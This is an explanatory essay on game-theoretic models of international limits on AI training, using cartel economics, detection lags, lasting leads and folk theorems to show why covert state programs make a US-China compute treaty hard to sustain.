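# Lasting Gains from Undetected Cheating on AI Limits

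## What are AI limits, and how could rivals keep them without an enforcer?

An AI limit is an agreed cap or pause on developing artificial intelligence (AI), such as a ceiling on the computation used to train a new system. Most people who favour a limit fear that companies and governments will build systems far more capable than humans before anyone knows how to control them. A limit would have to bind rivals, above all the United States and China, and no court or police force could make either country obey it.

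Rivals can keep a bargain without an enforcer if they would lose more than they gain by breaking it. Under reciprocal restraint, each side keeps to the limit because it expects that if it cheats, the other will stop complying too. Firms in illegal price cartels have kept their agreements this way, and nuclear powers sometimes have too. This works only if someone detects cheating and responds before the cheater has got what it wanted.

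### What a limit would restrict

A developer trains a modern AI model by running data through many specialised chips, which adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. A treaty can cap the amount of calculation, control the chips, or restrict research that gets more capability out of each calculation.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the race towards superintelligence, has drafted an agreement that does all of these. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) measures training in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. It prohibits any training run above 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must get approval and accept monitoring. Smaller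 runs need neither. An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at best, so a thousand of them working at 40 percent of that speed would reach the upper limit in about a month.

MIRI set the upper line below the amount of training some existing models had already used. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so the draft would forbid anyone to repeat either run. Scher and colleagues chose a low line deliberately because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they would rather err on the strict side. The parties could move both lines later.

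A ceiling on operations also becomes less restrictive over time, because better algorithms and data let a run of 10^24 operations produce a better model each year. The research restrictions are meant to address this. They cover work that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would check on researchers through methods such as interviews and whistleblowers. This looks like the weak point of the scheme, since developing a new idea doesn't require a warehouse or a supply of electricity that inspectors could detect.

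Chips are easier to police because they are expensive and specialised, a frontier model needs thousands of them, and few companies can make them. The coalition behind the treaty would find the existing chips, count new ones as they leave the factory, and monitor how their owners use them. People could keep using today's AI systems. To find undeclared chips, governments would combine supply-chain records, power-consumption data, short-notice inspections, informants and spying. Estimates differ on how many chips a determined state could still hide.

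The draft agreement provides for enforcement through export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt a dangerous project. These measures might well work against a small country. But an Executive Council would govern the agreement, and its first two members would be the United States and China. If either ran a covert program (secret AI development that breaks the limit), the only body able to punish it would be one on which it held half the seats. Scher and colleagues expect every party to want assurance that the others have no secret projects, and they give special weight to whether Washington and Beijing can check on each other independently. Enforcement between the two countries therefore depends on how each responds if it discovers the other cheating.

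A country that paused alone wouldn't achieve much either. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States did so, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

### Where the talks stand

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have a dialogue about AI and an agreement to set up an incident channel, but no binding limit on training.

The US and China agreed to set up an AI safety channel at their September summit in Washington and scheduled a round of AI talks for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They reached no formal AI agreement at the summit, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also described modest plans for the dialogue, saying the two sides would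 share methods for testing models and alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for lasting human control of AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders liked the idea of "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". It also reports that he said on the same day that he would not allow strong regulation.

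The most concrete result of the meeting between Trump and Xi was an understanding that humans must take part in any major military decision that involves AI. Bessent announced it a day later, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. The understanding covers how armies use AI and does not limit what developers can train. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

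The tools for checking whether rivals are keeping to an AI limit aren't ready. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the options in late November and found that some are more mature than others, and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries still need research and testing.

### Why each side is tempted to cheat

Game theorists usually model this problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners that gave it its name. In the AI version, two sides, A and B, each choose in secret whether to keep the limit or cheat. The scores below are invented. A's score comes first in each cell, and higher is better.

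| | B keeps the limit | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 3 points by keeping it too and 5 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 by keeping the limit and 1 by cheating. Cheating is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so they end up racing and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping the limit.

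Whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what the two governments believe. A leader who is convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone, its builders included, has no reason to put the payoff for cheating at 5. If that payoff is 2 instead, keeping the limit becomes the best reply to a partner who keeps it. Each side then needs only reassurance about the other (game theorists call this version a stag hunt). That can still fail, because a side that doubts its partner will cheat out of fear. But governments currently talk as if there is something to gain from being ahead. When Bessent announced the military understanding, he also said that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. The prisoner's dilemma is the safer assumption for anyone designing a treaty.

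### What repetition changes

A treaty runs for years, and each year both governments decide again whether to comply. Each can therefore promise to keep the limit as long as the other does, and threaten to go back to racing if it catches the other cheating. The dilemma looks hopeless when the two sides play it only once, because neither can make this threat.

Suppose A cheats this year and B finds out by the end of it. A gets 5 this year instead of 3, a gain of 2. From next year on both sides race, and A gets 1 a year instead of 3, a loss of 2 every year forever. Whether the gain outweighs the losses depends on A's discount rate, the yearly rate at which it values later payoffs less than present ones. At a rate of 10 percent, an endless loss of 2 a year starting next year is equivalent to losing 20 today, so A would be foolish to cheat for a gain of 2. The rate would have to exceed 100 percent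 for cheating to leave A better off. That is a very high rate, but a leader who expects to lose office soon, or who thinks the treaty will collapse anyway, may discount the future very steeply.

The threat has to be believable, and in this game it is. Once A is racing, B gets 1 by racing too and 0 by keeping to the limits, so carrying out the threat is in B's interest. The agreement also can't have a known last year. Neither side could punish cheating in that year, so both would cheat. Because both would expect this, they would have no reason to comply the year before either, and so on back to the first year.

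### When nobody can see clearly

In the example so far, B has caught A within the year. Real governments have imperfect monitoring. They see satellite pictures, power bills, chip shipments and the occasional defector, and have to guess the rest.

The obvious result of undetected cheating is a delay in B's response. With the same scores and a discount rate of 10 percent, A should still keep the limit if it could gain from cheating for five years before B responded, but should cheat if it could gain for ten. Ten years of extra gains are worth about 13.5 points today, and the losses after them are worth about 8.5.

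False alarms can also end an agreement. An honest side may build a data centre for weather forecasting that looks a lot like a training site from orbit. If such a mistake has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, and both sides go back to racing at the first alarm, the agreement has only about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years, even if nobody cheats. Governments can reduce this risk by insisting on better evidence before they act, or by responding to a suspicious sign with something milder than a full return to racing. But better evidence takes time to gather, and a real cheater can keep cheating in the meantime.

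### The timeline of cheating and response

The time between the first act of cheating and an effective answer has two parts, with different causes and different remedies.

The detection lag runs from the start of cheating until the other side has a finding it is willing to act on. That can be long after the first clue, because analysts may argue over the clue for months and a president may prefer not to believe it. The response delay runs from that finding until the response takes effect. A government that wants to resume racing needs time to decide, bring its chips back into service, reassemble its research teams and train a new model.

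A lead is how far one side's AI capability is ahead of the other's, and it can be expressed in months of progress. It becomes decisive once the other side can no longer restore its position by any response. The conversion time is how long a covert program needs to gain a decisive lead. The response window is the longest detection lag that still leaves time for an effective response, and it equals the conversion time minus the response delay.

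With made-up figures, the timeline looks like this:

```
0                             10                16    18                24  months
|-----------------------------|-----------------|-----|-----------------|
|        detection lag        | response delay  |
|                   response window                   | response delay  |
|                            conversion time                            |
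```

In this example, cheating starts in month 0 and would produce a decisive lead in month 24. The other side needs 6 months to answer, so it has a response window of 18 months in which to find out. If it finds out in month 10, its answer takes effect in month 16 and the cheater fails to get a decisive lead. If it finds out in month 20, the cheater is still four months short of a decisive lead, but the answer takes effect in month 26, two months too late.

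Cutting the response delay by a month widens the detection window by a month, so a side that can't improve its spying may get the same protection by preparing its response in advance. If the response delay is longer than the conversion time, even instant detection would come too late. It may also be that no covert program could reach a decisive lead. Detection would then have no deadline, and a would-be cheater would have to consider what a smaller lead is worth and how long it would last.

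In the repeated game above, a cheater that gets caught drops to a score of 1, level with the other side, and keeps no advantage from the years of cheating. This is roughly right for a price cartel, because the extra sales stop once the other firms match the lower price, and economists can work out how slow detection can get before the cartel breaks down. But a government that has secretly trained a better model still has it when the other side finds out. It also keeps what its researchers learned, and it may be able to use the model to build the next one faster. The other side can carry out its threat and resume racing, but it starts from behind. What happens to reciprocal restraint when cheating leaves a lasting lead?

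## How much undetected cheating can a price cartel survive?

A price cartel is a group of firms that agree to charge more than they would if they competed. Such an agreement is easier to sustain than an agreement to limit AI, because a firm that cheats gains no lasting lead. For firms with ordinary patience, keeping to the agreement can be more profitable than cheating, even if cheating would go undetected for several years.

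### How firms catch a secret discount

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) treats policing a cartel as a problem of information. Suppose several firms agree on a price and one of them quietly offers a large customer a discount. That firm wins extra sales at a price still well above its costs, and its rivals can't see the invoice. Once they find out, they cut their own prices and the advantage disappears, so enforcing the agreement is mostly a matter of detecting secret discounts.

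Secret discounts are more likely to leak the more customers receive them. If each customer has a 1 percent chance of tipping off a rival, a firm that gives discounts to 100 customers runs a 63 percent risk of discovery, and with 1,000 customers discovery is practically certain. So a cheater will stick to a few big buyers. Rivals can't rely on what those buyers say, because buyers often invent offers from other sellers to get a better price. Stigler concluded that firms have to watch for customers changing supplier, since even a hidden discount is only worth giving if it brings in business.

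Customers also switch sellers for innocent reasons, which makes cheating hard to detect. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (Carlton and Peltzman, 2010) compares this to a dice game. If a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20, that could easily be bad luck. If the player loses at the same rate over 1,000 rounds, or 400 times, the die is almost certainly crooked. The cheat keeps winning during the many extra rounds it takes to be sure.

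Stigler calculated how much a cheater could gain undetected if rivals became suspicious only at a pattern of losses that chance would produce about one time in ten. His example was a market with ten sellers and 100 buyers, in which a buyer has a 90 percent chance of returning to its usual supplier. The cheater could raise its sales by 5.4 percent with customers taken from each rival, or by about 50 percent with customers from all nine. If the nine rivals pooled their records, the safe gain would fall to about 29 percent, which is still large.

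A cartel that can't detect cheating well can also make cheating less tempting. Stigler expected such cartels to set prices only slightly above the competitive level. They would make less money, but each member would also gain less from offering a secret discount.

### The longest lag a cartel can tolerate

Suppose each firm earns a profit of c a year while everyone colludes. A cheater earns d a year until its rivals find out, which takes L years. The cartel then ends, and every firm earns p a year forever. Cheating is more profitable than colluding, and competing is less profitable, so d > c > p. Firms can change prices within days, so the response delay is negligible and L is the detection lag.

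At a discount rate of r, a dollar received t years from now is worth e^(−rt) dollars today. An honest firm's profits are therefore worth c/r in total. A cheater's are worth:

```
(d/r) × (1 − e^(−rL))  +  (p/r) × e^(−rL)
   profit while hidden      profit after discovery
```

Honesty pays if c/r is at least as large as this sum. Multiplying through by r and rearranging gives e^(−rL) ≥ (d − c)/(d − p), and taking logarithms gives the longest lag at which a firm will stay honest:

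```
L ≤ (1/r) × ln[(d − p)/(d − c)]
```

If c is 10, d is 15, p is 5 and the discount rate is 10 percent a year, the fraction in the brackets is 10/5, or 2. Its natural logarithm is 0.69, and dividing by 0.1 gives about 6.9 years. At that lag, the cheater's extra profit and its later losses are each worth 25 today. The invented scores in the AI game above (3, 5 and 1) give the same fraction, so A could safely be left with a five-year lag there but not a ten-year one.

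The table shows how the limit changes with the discount rate and the temptation to cheat, keeping c at 10 and p at 5.

| Discount rate | Cheater earns 12 | Cheater earns 15 | Cheater earns 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 125 years | 69 years | 22 years |
| 5% | 25 years | 14 years | 4.5 years |
| 10% | 12.5 years | 6.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 20% | 6.3 years | 3.5 years | 1.1 years |

In this model, the permitted lag grows without bound as the discount rate approaches zero. The cheater gains for a limited number of years and loses in every year after that, so a patient enough firm would stay honest even if its rivals took half a century to notice cheating.

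The permitted lag of 6.9 years at a discount rate of 10 percent assumes that the punishment lasts forever. If the firms instead compete for five years after discovery and then go back to colluding, the permitted lag falls to 3.3 years. Even a perfectly patient firm would cheat if the lag were longer than five years, because it would gain 5 a year for longer than it lost 5 a year.

Some evidence suggests that patience matters in practice. Levenstein and Suslow, in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, studied more than 500 cartels that the US government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found that cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high. The formula predicts this, because high rates make future profits worth less today. Among international cartels, however, market interest rates seem to have mattered little, while financial trouble at individual firms made a break-up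 more likely.

### Punishing on doubtful evidence

So far the rivals have eventually learned for certain that someone cheated. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984), they never do. Each firm secretly chooses how much to produce, and all of them see only the market price. A low price might mean that a firm produced more than agreed or that customers bought less that week.

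The firms deal with this by agreeing on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, each firm produces its restricted share. If the price drops below it, they all go back to producing what they would without an agreement. This price war lasts for a fixed time, and then they resume colluding. A firm tempted to produce a bit more has to weigh the extra profit today against a higher chance of setting off a war. For the cartel to hold, the trigger price and the length of the war must make the expected loss from cheating at least as large as the gain.

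In this model no firm ever cheats, but price wars still happen because demand is sometimes weak. Every firm knows that the others were honest, since each can work out that cheating wouldn't have been profitable. They have to start a price war anyway, because if they forgave low prices on the grounds that nobody had cheated, cheating would carry no penalty and some firm would start doing it.

This arrangement can cost honest firms a lot of money. In Green and Porter's example, prices are reported weekly, the price has a 2.5 percent chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The firms therefore have about one price war a year and spend roughly a fifth of their time fighting them, even though no firm has cheated. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the cartel that set American rail freight rates in the 1880s. In Green and Porter's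 model, such price wars sustain the cartel, though Stigler would have taken them as a sign that it was falling apart.

Getting noisy evidence sooner doesn't always help firms cooperate, as Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*. When partners can see each other's actions perfectly, shortening the reporting lag has the same effect as lowering the interest rate, and both help cooperation. When the signals are noisy and the partners are patient, releasing the information later can support more cooperation.

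Suppose, for example, that two firms receive a monthly report on whether the market looks suspicious. The report is bad in 20 percent of months when neither firm cheats and in 60 percent of months when one does. A firm gains 5 from a month of cheating. If the firms see every report as it comes out and a bad one starts a price war, cheating raises the chance of a war by 40 percentage points, so a war has to cost each firm at least 12.5 to deter cheating. But honest firms still get a bad report one month in five, which costs each of them at least 2.5 a month on average.

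Now suppose an accountant keeps the reports sealed for two months, and the firms fight only if both are bad. Two honest months produce two bad reports 4 percent of the time. Cheating in one of the months raises that to 12 percent, so a war must now cost 62.5 to deter it. The war is five times as costly but happens much less often, so honest firms lose an average of 2.5 every two months, half the previous rate. Cheating in both months doesn't pay either, because it gains 10 but adds 20 to the expected penalty.

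The reports have to stay sealed for this to work. If the firms learned that the first month's report was clean, they would know that no price war could follow, so either could cheat in the second month without being punished. The accountant can use a single threat to deter cheating in both months because the firms don't know the first month's result.

A cartel can delay the reports only so long. With three months of sealed reports, the price war would have to cost more than 300, and firms can't threaten to destroy more profit than they expect to earn. The accountant must also collect the evidence as carefully as before, with only its release delayed. Most importantly, the later punishment must still be able to outweigh whatever the cheater gained while the reports were sealed.

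### Faster reactions in the laboratory

Real firms don't publish their detection lags, so Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, used students at the University of California, Santa Cruz to test the effect of speed. In each session, the students played more than 30 anonymous prisoner's dilemmas, each lasting 60 seconds and with a new partner. If both players cooperated, each earned points at a rate of 10. If only one defected, the defector earned 14 or 18, depending on the version, and the cooperator earned nothing. If both defected, each earned 4 or 8.

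In one version of Friedman and Oprea's one-minute game, players could change their choice at any moment and immediately see their partner's, and the median pair cooperated 89 percent of the time. When Friedman and Oprea divided the minute into eight turns, so that a player had to wait up to seven and a half seconds to respond, the figure dropped to 25 percent. When players made a single choice for the whole minute, it was zero.

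The students in the fast version behaved much as the theory would suggest. When one defected, the other typically retaliated in about 0.6 seconds, so defecting gained almost nothing, and most early defectors soon went back to cooperating. Cooperation usually held until the last few seconds, even though everyone knew when the minute would end, and in theory that knowledge should have ruined cooperation from the start.

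Friedman and Oprea then varied the number of turns from 2 to 60. Cooperation never developed with two or four turns, and with 60 it came close to the level in the fast version. In between, it fell almost in a straight line as the wait between turns grew. Their model predicted that cooperation would fall by about four percentage points for each extra hundredth of the game that a player had to wait, and the results were close to that.

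The size of the temptation mattered much more when reactions were slow. When the payoffs least favoured cooperation (18 for defecting alone and 8 for mutual defection), the median pair still cooperated 81 percent of the time in the fast version, but not at all in the version with eight turns. This is a reason for anyone designing an agreement with a long detection lag to work on the payoffs as well as the inspections.

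These subjects were students playing for a few cents a point, and they saw their partner's choices without error. Speed may also help less in groups. In *Continuous time and communication in a public-goods experiment* (Oprea, Charness and Friedman, 2014), subjects decided how much to contribute to a shared pot, and continuous play had a weaker effect than in the prisoner's dilemma. When the subjects could also chat, the median player contributed everything.

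### How real cartels police themselves

Members of actual cartels talk to each other a great deal, and many cartels last for years. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed a wide range of studies and found that cartels last about five years on average. Many collapse within a year, but many others last between five and ten years, and a few survive for decades.

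Cheating ends some cartels, but less often than Stigler's theory would suggest. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels more often failed because new firms entered the market, or because the members couldn't agree on how to adjust the deal when conditions changed. Successful cartels preferred to set up joint sales agencies, or to report their sales regularly to each other or to a third party. They made little use of price wars, which are expensive for everyone. Prosecutors caught many of the cartels in these studies, so nobody knows how typical they are.

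The lysine cartel is unusually well documented because the FBI secretly recorded its meetings. Lysine is an additive for animal feed, and in the early 1990s a few companies, including Archer Daniels Midland in the United States and Ajinomoto in Japan, dominated the world market. They fixed prices and divided up sales volumes worldwide, according to a speech by Griffin (2000), a senior official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division.

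According to the European Commission's decision against the lysine cartel, each company had a sales quota and the members exchanged their sales figures. Score sheets listed the targets next to the actual sales. If the figures were honest, this removed much of Stigler's problem of detecting cheating. The U.S. Department of Justice has said that the lysine companies also used compensation schemes to carry out their agreement, and that investigators have repeatedly found the same methods in other international cartels.

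One common form of compensation is the buy-back, in which a firm that has sold too much buys the product from a firm that has sold too little. Suppose a firm sells 1,000 tonnes over its quota at a discounted price of $2.40 a kilogram, and the cartel makes it buy 1,000 tonnes from a rival at the official price of $2.50. The firm receives $2.4 million for its extra sales and pays the rival $2.5 million. Its production costs even out because the tonnes it buys replace ones it would otherwise have made, so it loses $100,000 by cheating. The rival recovers the sales it missed. *How Do Cartels Operate?* (2006), a study of about 20 European Commission decisions, describes buy-backs as well as punishments, and reports that cartels monitored their members' sales more closely than their prices.

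Compensation lets a cartel survive much longer detection lags. In the example with profits of 10, 15 and 5, a cheater that had to repay half its extra profit with interest, and then faced the same endless price war, would stay honest at lags of up to 11 years instead of 6.9. If it had to repay all its extra profit with interest, cheating wouldn't be profitable at any lag. Stigler similarly called quotas, combined with inspection of output and redistribution of gains, the ideal way to enforce a cartel. Compensation works because the cheater gains money and sales, which it can hand back after discovery, unlike the knowledge a government would gain from secretly training an AI model.

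## What changes when the gains from cheating last?

When the cartel condition includes a lasting lead from cheating, cheating must be detected sooner for an agreement to survive. In some cases, greater patience among the parties also no longer helps sustain the agreement.

The model below illustrates what the permitted lag depends on. Its numbers are invented because nobody has measured their equivalents for AI, so its results are not estimates of the lag in a real treaty.

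### A lead that outlasts discovery

As in the cartel model, c, d and p are a side's yearly earnings from complying, from undetected cheating and from an even race. The cheater's lead now grows at a steady speed, a, while it stays hidden, so a detection lag of L years gives it a lead of aL. After discovery both sides advance equally fast and the lead stays the same size. Each unit of lead is worth v a year to the side that holds it, so the cheater earns p + vaL a year from then on. Honesty pays if:

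```
c  ≥  d × (1 − e^(−rL))  +  (p + vaL) × e^(−rL)
```

The only new term is vaL. With c still at 10, d at 15, p at 5 and the discount rate at 10 percent, the permitted lag falls from 6.9 years to about 1.64 if each year of hidden work adds 2.5 a year to the cheater's later earnings (va = 2.5). A cheater caught at that point has gained an extra 5 a year for 1.64 years. It then earns 9.1 a year instead of 10, whereas in the cartel its earnings would have dropped to 5. The gain and the loss are each worth about 7.6 today.

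These figures assume that the other side can respond immediately. If it needed six months to respond, it would have to discover the cheating within about 1.1 years.

Unlike in the cartel, the permitted lag now has an upper limit, however patient the players are. As the discount rate approaches zero, it rises only to:

```
L = (c − p)/(va) = 5/2.5 = 2 years
```

After two years of hidden work, the cheater earns 5 a year from the race and another 5 from its lead, which adds up to the 10 a year it earned under the agreement. The other side can carry out its threat to resume racing, but the cheater is then no worse off than under the agreement, and it has already gained from two years of cheating. Caring more about the future therefore doesn't deter a government from cheating, because its later earnings are the same either way.

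### Speed and permanence

Most leads shrink. The side that is behind can copy published methods, hire away researchers or steal the model. Suppose that after discovery the lead erodes at a rate of δ, losing the same proportion of its remaining size each year. After t years the lead is worth vaL × e^(−δt) a year, and discounting multiplies that by e^(−rt). The total over all years is vaL/(r + δ), compared with vaL/r for a permanent lead. Erosion therefore multiplies vaL by r/(r + δ) in the condition for honesty.

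When δ is 0.5, half the lead is gone in about 17 months. At a discount rate of 10 percent, such a lead is worth a sixth as much as a permanent one, and the permitted lag rises back to about 4.7 years. The table compares the three cases at different discount rates.

| Discount rate | No lasting lead | Permanent lead | Lead that erodes (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 1.96 years | 45 years |
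| 5% | 14 years | 1.81 years | 9.2 years |
| 10% | 6.9 years | 1.64 years | 4.7 years |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 1.37 years | 2.5 years |

The 45-year figure is unrealistic, because no covert program would keep gaining at the same speed for that long. But patience clearly discourages cheating again once the lead erodes. A very patient government wants to avoid the long race that would follow, and cares more about that than about the few years in which the lead is worth something.

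A lead that builds faster shortens the permitted lag, while a permanent lead limits how much a lower discount rate can lengthen it. If an eroding lead builds twice as fast, the permitted lag at a discount rate of 10 percent falls from 4.7 years to 3.5, but at 1 percent it is still about 32 years. If a permanent lead builds at only a fifth of the original speed, the permitted lag at 10 percent is 4.4 years, longer than for the fast eroding lead. But at 1 percent it is only about 9 years, and it stays within 10 years however low the discount rate.

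Two stable governments with long horizons can tolerate fairly slow inspectors under a treaty if a lead from cheating builds quickly but then fades. If the lead lasts, inspectors have to catch the cheating by a fixed deadline, and that deadline stays the same however much the governments care about the long run.

### When cheating costs money first

A firm that secretly undercuts a cartel makes more money from the first day. A covert AI program is more likely to lose money at first, because the state has to buy chips, hide them and pay researchers whose results it can't openly sell. These early losses might discourage cheating.

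Making cheating unprofitable while it is hidden lengthens the permitted lag less than one might expect. Suppose the cheater earns 8 a year while hidden, less than the 10 it would earn by complying, and gains a permanent lead as before. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the permitted lag is about 2.2 years, compared with 1.64 when cheating was profitable from the start. For an extremely patient government, the limit is still two years, because the losses while hiding are temporary and the lead is permanent.

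Patience now also shortens the permitted lag, which is about 2.5 years at a discount rate of 20 percent, 2.2 years at 10 percent and barely more than two years at 1 percent. Cheating has become an investment, with losses early and gains later, so it appeals more to patient players.

Economists have found the same reversal in models of armed conflict. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) showed that rivals may waste more on conflict when they value the future more. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) studied two sides that can share a prize every round or fight over it, where the loser of a fight drops out for good.

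Some invented numbers show how their mechanism works. Say the prize is 10 a round, each side spends 2 a round on arms, and a fight destroys 4 of the prize. Sharing the prize leaves each side with 3 a round. Fighting gives each side an even chance of winning the remaining 6, which is 1 on average after subtracting the spending on arms. In every later round the winner takes all 10 and has no rival to arm against, so each side's expected return is 5. Fighting therefore leaves each side with 2 less now and an average of 2 more in each later round, so it is the better choice if the players expect more than one further round.

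McBride and Skaperdas then tested the idea in a laboratory. They had subjects choose between a certain payoff from settling and a gamble on conflict, and varied the chance that the game would continue. Subjects chose conflict more often when the game was more likely to continue, and the difference was clearest in comparison with single-round games. In Tingley's bargaining experiments, where the players' relative strength changed over time, a higher chance of repeated play similarly made wasteful outcomes more common.

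Neither experiment closely resembles a covert AI program, because the subjects knew they were in a contest and nobody could prepare in secret. The experiments do support the narrower claim that people respond to a lasting advantage as the models predict, and that a long future can push them towards conflict.

### What suspicion does

The discussion so far has considered cheating by only one side. If both sides run covert programs at the same speed, their leads cancel out. This gives each side a reason to start a program as insurance against the other's.

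This example again uses sides A and B, with a detection lag of one year, a discount rate of 10 percent and the original payoffs of 10, 15 and 5. It assumes that a side earns nothing while it complies and the other cheats, and that a lead lowers the payoff of the side behind by as much as it raises the payoff of the side ahead. If B complies, A loses 17.9 in present value by cheating, so A should keep the limit if it trusts B. If B cheats and A complies, A earns nothing for a year and then 2.5 a year racing from behind. If A cheats too, it earns 5 a year from the start, which is worth 27.4 more in present value. A should therefore cheat if it thinks the chance that B is cheating is more than about 39 percent.

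Without a lasting lead, that threshold is about 89 percent. A firm in a cartel can risk trusting a rather dubious partner because the worst outcome is one bad year. When the lead is permanent, one bad year puts the honest side behind for good, so much weaker suspicions are enough to make it cheat. The earlier figure of 1.64 years therefore holds only for a government that is sure of its partner.

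### When the lead becomes decisive

In the model so far, the side that has fallen behind can always race, and at worst it stays behind. Suppose instead that the cheater reaches a decisive lead at the end of the conversion time and earns w a year from then on, whatever the other side does.

If w is higher than c, a patient enough government gains by cheating whenever it expects to stay hidden beyond the response window. Threatening a harsher punishment doesn't help, because nobody can carry it out once that window has closed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an AI pause, also assumes that once a secret advance has gone unanswered for too long, its result is final.

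If w is 20 and the race is worth 5, a very patient government will comply only if it thinks the other side has at least a two-thirds chance of detecting cheating in time. If w is 50, that chance must be almost 90 percent.

### Why the folk theorems don't apply

The idea that repetition can sustain cooperation rests on a general result in game theory called the folk theorem. Roughly, if players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than their floor, which is the lowest long-run payoff that the others can hold them to. In the race between A and B, the floor is 5, so a mutual limit worth 10 to each qualifies.

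The ordinary version assumes that the players face the same game every round. An AI race changes as the sides advance, so the relevant theory is stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In a stochastic game, the payoffs depend on a state, such as the size of a lead, and the players' actions help determine the next state.

*A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) extended the result to such games. *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2009) extended it further to games in which players see only imperfect signals of what the others do. An AI limit also combines a changing state with doubtful evidence, but both results assume that, for very patient players, the starting state makes no difference in the long run. The same outcomes must be achievable from every state, and each player's floor must be the same in all of them.

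A decisive lead violates this condition. B can hold A to 5 a year by racing before A has such a lead, but with w at 20, B can't hold A below 20 afterwards. Game theorists call such a state absorbing because the game never leaves it.

A similar theorem shows more exactly how eroding leads differ from permanent ones. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, require that no single player can prevent the game from reaching any of its states. They mention a model in which firms gain know-how by making sales and lose it through forgetting, which meets the condition because a firm that is ahead can still fall back. A lead that erodes is similar. A permanent lead does not meet the condition, even if it isn't decisive, because the side that is ahead can prevent the game from returning to parity.

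Fudenberg and Yamamoto also point out that any one-shot game can be written as a stochastic game whose first round leads to an absorbing state, which the game never leaves. If a single successful act of cheating settles everything that follows, an AI treaty is close to a one-shot game even if it has no end date, and cheating is the better choice in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

When the gains from cheating last, governments lose the general guarantee that enough patience makes cooperation possible. Cooperation may still be possible when the theorems' conditions aren't met. For example, if the absorbing state were a disaster for everyone, no player would want to enter it.

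Patience can even have erratic effects in these games. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (Renault and Ziliotto, 2014) gives an example in which two players can benefit from a deal only if one takes all the income for a number of rounds and the other then takes it forever. Each insists on half the total value. If both value next round's income at exactly half of this round's, they can split the value equally by giving the first player one round. If they value it at 60 percent, no whole number of rounds gives equal shares, so they can't agree. As the players become more patient, the deal repeatedly becomes possible at certain exact percentages and impossible between them.

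### When patient rivals have to fight

In some games with a point of no return, patient players can't cooperate at all. In *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, Wiseman (2016) studied firms that can fix prices together or start a price war. A firm that loses money for long enough goes bankrupt and never comes back. Each firm's financial strength varies over time, and a stronger firm is more likely to survive a war.

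Suppose two firms could share a profit of 100 a year, and one of them currently has a 70 percent chance of bankrupting the other in a price war. For very patient firms the losses during the war hardly matter, so fighting is worth about 70 a year to the stronger firm, compared with 50 from an equal split. The weaker firm could offer it 70 not to fight. But the firms' relative strength changes over time, and when the weaker firm becomes the stronger one it will no longer want to pay. The firm that is strong today foresees this and attacks while it has the advantage. Wiseman proved that, under conditions like these, sufficiently patient firms start a price war almost immediately and continue until at most one is left.

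Real firms have fought such wars. Wiseman describes a contest in the 1820s between steamboat companies running between New Jersey and Manhattan. The Union Line, run by Cornelius Vanderbilt, at one point cut its fare to zero and offered passengers a free dinner. Its poorer competitor, the Exchange Line, eventually collapsed.

The closest parallel to a decisive AI lead is a model by Kawakami and Yoshida (1997), which Wiseman summarises. In the model, whichever firm breaks the agreement first is certain to win the price war that follows. If the firms are patient compared with the length of that war, each wants to move before the other and collusion is impossible.

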